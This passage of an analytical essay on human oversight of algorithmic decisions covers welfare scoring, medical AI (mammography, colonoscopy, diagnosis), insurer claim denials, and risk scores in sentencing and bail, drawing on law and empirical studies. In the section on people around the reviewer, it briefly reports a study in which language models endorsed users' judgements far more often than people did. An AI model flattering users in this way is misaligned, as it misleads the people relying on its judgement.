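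The 2026 Regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some Annex I products if other safety legislation protects people at least as well. This power doesn't cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to provide competent overseers. Organisations that provide or use AI already have a general duty to promote "AI literacy", but the amendments softened it. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

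### Decisions that Italy reserves to people

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is more direct and names the people who decide. AI may help with prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but doctors always make the decision. Public bodies may use AI to support their work, but the official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the resulting measure. Judges make every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. In cases about an algorithm that placed teachers, Italian administrative courts had already insisted on human involvement. Some US states now allow only clinicians to make an insurer's decision to refuse treatment.

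This clearly establishes who is answerable. It is much less specific about what an official has to do before signing, although public bodies must adopt technical, organisational and training measures for responsible use. An official who signs whatever the software proposes has still formally made the decision. If the office buys an opaque program and sets an impossible workload, making that official the only responsible person could even create a legally sanctioned moral crumple zone.

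### An officer who confirms 200 scores a day

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that scores each housing claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that something is wrong with it, and recommends suspending the payment if the score is above 70. One officer confirms 200 recommendations a day, 170 to continue a payment and 30 to suspend one. If she works seven and a half hours without a break, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each, but reading a file properly takes 15 minutes.

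The reviewer has a "change" button, but nobody has told her how the program produces its scores. Over 220 working days she confirmed all 44,000 scores, including 6,600 suspensions. Claimants later won appeals against 400 of the suspensions on evidence already in their files.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably broken, unless a national law authorises automated suspensions and protects claimants | Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and she lacks the knowledge and time to assess the cases |
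| UK Act, general rule | Not necessarily broken | The decisions are probably solely automated, but the office may make them if it provides the safeguards |
| UK Act, test for intelligence services, if it applied to her | Passed | She has an opportunity to reject each score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly met by the provider | A trained person with enough time might be able to understand and override the scores |
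| AI Act, Article 26, once it applies | Probably broken by the office | She has no training in the system, and her workload prevents proper review |
| Italy's Law 132 | Met in form, doubtful in substance | An official makes each decision and can change it, but hardly exercises that power |

The 400 successful appeals are stronger evidence than the number 200, because they show that the files contained errors she could have found and didn't. The number 200 is inconclusive by itself, since two minutes might be plenty if she only had to confirm that a rent figure matched a tenancy agreement.

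Under the GDPR, the office would struggle to rely on consent, since a claimant who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse. If an outside company calculates the scores, the SCHUFA ruling suggests the company may be making decisions too. The AI Act offers claimants little for now. If the office installed the program in 2026, then as a public authority it may have until August 2030 to give the officer the training and support she already needs.

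### Whether the law asks for the impossible

Ben Green thinks better wording won't fix such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rested on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

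The benefits office fits this description well. If anyone objected to scoring poor people for suspected fraud, the office could truthfully say that an officer confirms every suspension, even though this check prevented none of the 400 mistakes.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the intended purpose and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office would have to test its officers on, say, 500 old cases with known answers, counting how many errors they caught at a rate of 200 cases a day, and would probably learn within a week that the arrangement did not work.

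People can oversee algorithms under some conditions, so the claim that they can't is too strong as a general rule. The West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice that they could check, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught more unsafe requests once they had the relevant facts. But people oversee badly under the conditions that employers usually give them. This dependence on conditions weakens Green's pessimism but supports his demand for evidence, because an agency can't know whether its own conditions allow good oversight until it tests them.

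Crootof and colleagues attribute the mistake to how policymakers think. The benefits office is a case of what they call the MABA-MABA trap, adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses. The officer may be better than the program at unusual cases, but with two minutes per score she won't recognise them. They also point out that law can encourage adding a person without requiring it, for instance through liability rules or by shielding decisions from challenge. Article 22 has a somewhat similar effect, since an office that can call its officer's involvement meaningful escapes the restrictions.

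"Humans in the Loop" (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that legislators should regulate the person and the machine as one system, including its design, the reviewer's working conditions and the organisation around them. It draws on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. US railway law, for example, limits how many hours a train crew can work, which does more for safety than requiring somebody to sit in the cab. The paper treats the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act is better because it specifies what the overseer must be able to do and gives the employer duties too, though it contains nothing as concrete as a limit on hours.

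### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the AI Act focuses too much on the relationship between one person and one system. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing comes from dealing with other people. If that is right, a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI system depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people its decisions affect.

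AI can weaken these relationships. An officer who sees a precise score has less reason to consult a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements, on average, 49 percent more often than people did. She expects professionals who get used to this to become less tolerant of criticism.

AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop in which Banks and her colleague Jacqueline Kernahan explored the problem. Participants played developers, reviewers or affected people in two real cases, one from healthcare and one from welfare. Every group had the same information, but each tended to assume that the others knew more and had more control. Participants also noticed that the developers had based both systems on the biased intuitions of the people who later had to check them, which made the unfairness hard for those reviewers to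 see.

A role-playing exercise can't measure how often this happens in real offices, but the benefits officer's situation shows why it matters. Staff in the appeals department know about the 400 reversals, and claimants know what the program got wrong, but the officer may never hear about either. A law could require the office to send the result of every appeal to the officer who confirmed the suspension and to the program's developers. That would restore some of the feedback that the human in the loop lost when the idea was applied outside engineering.

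### What individual review can still do

Defenders of individual review can accept most of this and still want a person to look at each serious decision. Institutions approve a system before it is used on any claimant. A board can learn that the program is right 94 percent of the time, but it can't foresee that one claimant's landlord will enter the wrong rent next March. A public hearing the following year will be too late for that claimant, who needs someone who can restore the payment before the rent is due.

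Institutions can also treat oversight as a formality. Ofqual's advisory group had no real power, and an agency could produce a long justification that nobody reads, much as an officer might routinely confirm a score. Green's approach at least requires evidence, which makes empty oversight easier to expose.

Some evidence for individual review is encouraging. In Michigan, the rate of false fraud accusations was lower when a person had reviewed the case. Individual reviewers also provide information that an institution needs. If several officers start overriding the program for claimants who have just moved house, the pattern may reveal a fault that nobody tested for.

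So Green and the defenders disagree less than it seems. His proposal allows individual review wherever an agency can show that it works, and a defender who cares about claimants has no reason to want review that doesn't work. They differ mainly over what should happen when nobody has good evidence about whether it works. Green would make the agency wait for evidence, while someone who sees human review as part of treating people with respect would keep the officer in place even if she corrected very few errors, provided that she actually considered each case.

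### When to leave the reviewer out

Human review takes time and delays decisions, so dropping it is sometimes sensible. Of the officer's 200 daily scores, 170 recommend continuing a payment. If the office let those take effect automatically, she would have 15 minutes for each of the 30 suspensions, which is how long it takes to read a file. Claimants with nothing wrong would also no longer have to wait for her approval.

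Some wrong payments would then continue, which can hurt taxpayers, and also claimants if the office later demands the money back. She could guard against this by examining five of the 170, chosen at random, each day. That would take 75 minutes and leave her 12.5 minutes for each suspension, still far more than she had before.

Some laws already distinguish between decisions that help people and decisions that harm them. The UK's separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018, as amended), cover only decisions with an adverse effect. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so an office in the EU might need a national law before it could automate even favourable decisions. German administrative law permits fully automated decisions if legislation authorises them and the official would have had no discretion.

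The same reasoning can justify automating some unfavourable decisions. If a tax return arrives three days late and the law sets a fixed penalty, an official who confirms each penalty notice adds little except delay and occasional errors. The taxpayer may have been in hospital, but the official wouldn't learn that from the file. Someone who can hear the taxpayer's explanation by phone and cancel the penalty would help more than someone who approves it beforehand. Review on request misses people who are too ill, frightened or badly informed to ask for it, so it suits a small penalty much better than the loss of someone's rent money.

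## Doctors and AI in medical decisions

Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Medicine comes closer to meeting this standard than most fields, because a biopsy or a later illness often shows whether the doctor or the software was right. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where a single diagnosis can involve several separate human judgements.

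### From a mammogram to a treatment

In the Swedish city of Malmö, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. MASAI, a large trial of AI in screening, used a different reading procedure for half the women, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each of their mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

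The woman's score is 10. The first radiologist knows this, but reads the images before seeing the software's marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist who studies the tissue and can say why a shadow looks like a tumour has evaluated the output. The second radiologist knows what the first concluded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions. If the images are hard to interpret, two radiologists discuss them at a consensus meeting. They decide to recall her for more tests.

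Once a tissue sample shows a small breast cancer, the question shifts from diagnosis to treatment. Surgeons can often remove either the lump, usually followed by radiotherapy, or the whole breast. As with the treatments that Benanti's two doctors recommend, there may be no single right answer. The surgeon can explain the risks and give advice, but the patient decides.

If her score had been 3, a single radiologist would have read the unmarked images, knowing the software had rated them low risk. Radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A radiologist who glanced at this woman's images and cleared them would have approved the low score without evaluating it.

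By contrast, radiologists were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1 percent unless the software's finding was an obvious false positive, so they needed a clear reason to decide against a recall but not to approve one. That seems acceptable when a recall only leads to tests that can correct a mistake, but the same rule would be much harder to defend for surgery.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

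The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists using AI found more cancers while doing 44 percent fewer readings. Screening could find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

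| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent and did so, but it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

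These results are good for the arrangement as a whole, but they don't show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone. The new procedure removed the second reader from about nine in ten examinations. MASAI therefore supports using fewer human reviewers and concentrating them where risk is highest.

### When the software is wrong

The best-known evidence that radiologists follow bad advice is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. As Sánchez describes it, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

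| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Several differences may explain the contrast with MASAI. In the experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with a system in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The form of the advice also differed. Dratsch's radiologists received a finished rating, and checking a rating takes much the same work as producing one. A mark on an image only shows the radiologist where to look, and looking takes seconds. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when its output is this easy to check.

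AI can still mislead radiologists when it leaves a cancer unmarked. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The researchers deliberately included many such cases, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. But the study shows that a radiologist who looks at every image isn't necessarily an independent check on what the software overlooks.

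Experience offers some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but in only 7 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings with or without the false mark. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy held up. Seniority isn't a guarantee, though, since Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which was a sensible precaution.

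A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when a reliable AI system becomes unreliable. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

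If every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, the physicians overrode the AI each time they answered correctly. They must then have rejected its answer more than half the time, yet most did not report that it had got worse. They could catch individual errors without noticing the overall decline.

One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, which is among the more promising remedies for over-reliance, but it did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in that block, so the physicians' first impressions may have been poor, and committing to them may have done harm. The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38 percent of participants were still in training, so it doesn't show that the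 remedy fails everywhere.

Doctors in real hospitals have also failed to notice AI performing badly. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of US hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out either figure, but the hospital can do so by comparing the alerts with what later happened to patients.

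### Whether doctors lose their skill

A doctor who relies on AI every day may become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. This matters for oversight even if the AI is always available, because the doctor needs those skills to notice what it has missed.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

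Budzyń and colleagues (2025) then studied how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648 unassisted examinations. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because patients were not randomly assigned. The patients could have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres could have changed.

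Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. With the AI, the seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5 percent of examinations, up from 31.9 percent. The AI made no clear difference to the six experienced doctors. After the researchers removed it, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

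Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. They also mention research in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on, which could explain how such a habit forms. If that is what happened in Poland, the effect may persist in a hospital that keeps using the AI.

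The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, where AI provides much of its benefit and where a loss of vigilance might appear first. A hospital could test its own staff by switching the AI off for a random sample of examinations and tracking the detection rate.

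### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

AI often diagnoses written cases better than doctors do, and doctors with access to it don't always do as well as the AI alone. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and raters who didn't know who had used AI scored their reasoning. The median score was 74 percent for physicians with the usual reference sources and 76 percent for those who could also use GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

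Doctors can do better with a system designed for collaboration. In a later randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians' accuracy was 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave it second, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using conventional resources. Collaboration brought the doctors up to roughly the AI's level, but neither group did detectably better than the AI alone.

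Results from 2026 favour AI further. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared diagnoses of emergency patients by two physicians and by o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing their source (Angelo, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, 2026), and the AI did better (NPR, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). In October, Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

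Doctors lose some of the benefit of AI by rejecting good advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss a correct suggestion in favour of their first impression and accept a wrong one that fits it. Epocrates reports that reluctance to follow algorithms appears in three-quarters of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

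### What is left of the final human say

These results weaken the argument that doctors should have the final say because they will correct the AI. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on the argument that physicians who oversee AI-assisted care could make it worse. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

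Nicholson Price, who wrote "Humans in the Loop" with Crootof and Kaminski, wants regulators to prepare for systems that need less supervision. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he proposes that developers test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts then audit random samples of its work. He argues this partly to improve access, since a clinic with no specialist gains little from software that only a specialist may use.

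Sánchez describes a trial in which software examined 900 people with diabetes for a disease of the retina, without a specialist checking its output. It correctly identified 87.2 percent of those with the disease and 90.7 percent of those without it. At that rate, the software would wrongly clear about 13 in every 100 people with the disease, which is less alarming for patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

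The comparisons also leave out some of what doctors do. The AI in the Harvard study worked from patients' records, which depended on somebody questioning and examining the patients. AI is improving at asking questions, so doctors' advantage there may shrink, but somebody still has to do the physical examination, such as pressing on the abdomen to check for pain. Adam Rodman, a member of the Harvard team, told NPR that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. None of the researchers thought the results justified replacing doctors.

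A patient may also want a doctor to be accountable for the diagnosis but, as with triage, that doctor does not have to review every output. In a bounded task with a measured error rate, such as reading retinal images, a clinic could reasonably let the software decide whom to refer and hold a doctor accountable for the service. Choosing a treatment is different because it depends on what the patient values.

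### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Health insurers provide the clearest case of approval without evaluation. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, whereas reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours.

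Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the insurer would pay for. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds, and the signature made it look as if a doctor had reviewed the claim.

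Cigna replied that PXDX was simple code-matching technology that didn't involve AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It added that nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment. The first point is fair, but a 1.2-second signature is no better when the software is simple. Cigna could pay matching claims quickly without refusing the others quickly, and a patient who has already had a test may still have to pay for it.

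Cigna could have made the better argument that a doctor may add nothing when a written policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, because the only task is to check the codes. But then the insurer should say that software applied the policy, and give the patient an easy way to reach someone who can consider an exception. Appeals alone are a weak safeguard. According to ProPublica, when Cigna considered adding one test to the system in 2014, it expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

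California responded with SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. As written, the law requires reviewers to evaluate each case, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum review time, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

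The same issue has since arisen in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and uses private companies' technology, including AI, to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Only a licensed clinician can refuse payment. But the companies receive a share of the money saved, which gives them a reason to favour refusals and keep reviews short. Medicare would need to publish how long clinicians spend on each refusal and how many refusals other doctors overturn on the same evidence before anyone could tell whether the clinicians actually evaluate the cases.

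### Liability for following advice and for rejecting it

A doctor who uses AI can face a legal claim for following its advice or for ignoring it. To prove negligence, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused harm.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed it** | Usually no harm to claim for | The patient may say that a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake |
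| **The doctor rejected it** | The patient may say that the doctor disregarded available information | Usually no harm to claim for |

The accepted standard depends on what doctors customarily do, and Sánchez points out that custom hasn't settled. Doctors don't yet customarily use AI, so failing to use it isn't yet negligent. The standard gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the software recommends an unusual dose, a doctor who gives the ordinary one is probably safer in court, even if the unusual dose would have been better for the patient. That protection will weaken as more hospitals adopt AI.

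Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first cases in which AI is a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to have reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it, and to write those reasons down. This advice is very close to the definition of evaluation. A doctor who wrote "pain reproduced by pressing on the rib, heart tracing normal" before sending a patient home against the software's advice would have a much better defence than one who wrote nothing, even if the patient later had a heart attack.

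*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that a hospital may share liability with the doctor if it deploys an untested tool or fails to train its staff, and a developer may be liable for a flawed system. But the doctor may still be responsible, because the final decision maker is expected to verify the output. The experiments suggest that this expectation is sometimes unfair. No individual doctor could have discovered from a few alerts that the sepsis program missed two-thirds of cases, so a patient harmed by such a failure has a stronger complaint against the hospital that never checked the program than against the doctor.

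In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that responsibility must stay with people because AI systems lack the autonomy and sentience that moral agency requires. They also oppose fully automated systems in medicine, but this doesn't follow from the first claim, because people can still be responsible for what an automated system does. For example, the company that makes retinal software and the clinic that uses it can both be liable for a missed case, even if no doctor approved the result.

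### The patient's part in the decision

In discussions of medical AI, the human in the loop is usually the doctor. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, think patients belong there too, as "fellow workers" who help interpret the software's output. They start from a form of Kantian ethics inspired by the philosopher Onora O'Neill.

Suppose a program rates a woman with heart failure as being at high risk of returning to hospital, partly because her record shows that she often misses her medication. The doctor could accept the score and plan closer supervision. If he shows her what it is based on, she may explain that she missed her tablets for one month, when she couldn't afford them, and has taken them ever since. Her correction requires no knowledge of machine learning, but it gives the doctor a reason to doubt the score and shows him that help with the cost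 may do her more good than supervision.

*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) applies a related requirement to the whole system. Under the idea of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio helped develop, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In medicine those people include patients, whose reasons can't affect the outcome if nobody listens to them or the system has no place for them. Ignoring patients in this way can be an *epistemic injustice*, which means wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, for instance by giving their word too little weight.

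Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss an AI system used in pain management. A program might rate a man who reports severe pain as likely to misuse opioids. His report should count as evidence about his condition, but a doctor who trusts the score may hear it as an attempt to obtain drugs. If he protests, the score may seem even more accurate. The doctor has full power to override the program but no longer treats what the patient says as evidence. Something similar can happen to clinicians if managers trust the software over their reports.

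Inviting patients to take part won't be enough if nobody acts on what they contribute. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that superficial participation can become a subtle form of exploitation, and they want companies and hospitals to change how they develop and introduce medical AI. Their position is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weight a patient's view should have. A system that prescribed opioids to everyone who asked would do what patients wanted and harm many of them. Taking the man seriously means examining him and being willing to change the plan if the findings support him, without assuming that he is right.

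Patients' contributions also vary with the task. A woman can't help a radiologist interpret a faint shadow on her mammogram, but she can mention a lump she has felt. In Swedish screening, radiologists can already recall women because of symptoms the women report. An unconscious patient can't take part, though a relative may know what the patient would have wanted.

Patients need more than access to the software to be involved in a decision. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* discusses a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which AI did very well on medical questions by itself, but people who used it made no better decisions, and sometimes worse ones. A doctor can help by showing the patient the main facts behind a recommendation and asking whether any are wrong or missing. The patient may then mention something that was never in the data and that a second reading of the scan could not reveal.

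## Judges and lawyers using AI

A judge who gives no reasons for a sentence has made a legal error even if the sentence is suitable, whereas a doctor who cures a patient has helped them even without being able to explain the diagnosis. The Wisconsin Supreme Court restated the rule for judges in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), under which a judge who doesn't explain a sentence has misused the power to impose it.

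A judge's reasons let a higher court check the decision and show the losing side what to dispute. The parties must also be able to respond to the information a judge uses, partly because a defendant is often the best person to correct a mistake in a report about them. A judge who sees a risk score therefore needs reasons for the sentence that hold up without the score, and the defendant needs to know enough about the score to challenge it. A judge who receives a draft ruling from software has to decide the case themselves and check the draft against the case file before signing it.

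Judges don't have to write every word of their opinions, since clerks have long drafted opinions for them to sign. The reasons a judge gives also don't always reveal what drove the decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, cites a study of judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Reasons can still be the judge's own in the sense that matters here if the judge has tested them against the evidence and is prepared to defend them in public.

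### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any reoffending, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

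The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in prison.

Loomis could read his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers that fed into them, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). Northpointe treated the rest as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could see how much each answer counted. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because he could check the answers and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. This right is limited, because Loomis could have corrected a wrong number of arrests but had no way to find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight.

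The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
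- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence, mainly because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He had used the scores to reinforce what he already thought of Loomis's record. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so the judge was partly counting the same record twice. A high score supports a judge's view only to the extent that it draws on information the judge hasn't already considered.

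### Why a warning may change nothing

The Loomis case gives a reason to doubt that warnings work. The report given to the trial judge already included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, but he still cited the scores when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, however, concluded that he had given them little or no weight.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes a direct test of the warnings. Researchers showed 50 past cases to 878 Americans with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. They also didn't make participants better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. Plainer wording made essentially no difference. Judges might respond differently from jurors, but they too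 would learn only that the score could be wrong, not whether it is wrong about this defendant or in which direction. A note that two of a defendant's arrests were for the same incident would give the judge something to act on.

The court's restrictions are also hard to apply. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack said that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Yet if a judge is evenly divided between prison and probation, a high score considered along with everything else can decide the outcome. If a score may never do this, it is unclear why a judge making that choice should see one. The difficulty is less serious when judges use scores to set the conditions of supervision, which the court allows. The court also allows a low score to help keep someone out of prison, which is hard to reconcile with its rule that scores may not determine who goes there.

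Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how relevant the tool was to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses were. This comes much closer to requiring evaluation than a warning does, because a judge can't easily write such an explanation without thinking about the tool. But few judges may know enough to write one. Abrahamson reported that the Supreme Court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

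### Bail decisions with and without a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports what it describes as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and concerned the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail, which the person must pay to be released.

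The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so nobody could manipulate them. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

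Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

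The judge agreed with the PSA three times out of four after seeing its recommendation (right-hand column), but would have agreed in most of those cases anyway (left-hand column). Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Few studies of human oversight can separate agreement from influence this clearly, because few have a comparison group in which the reviewer never saw the output.

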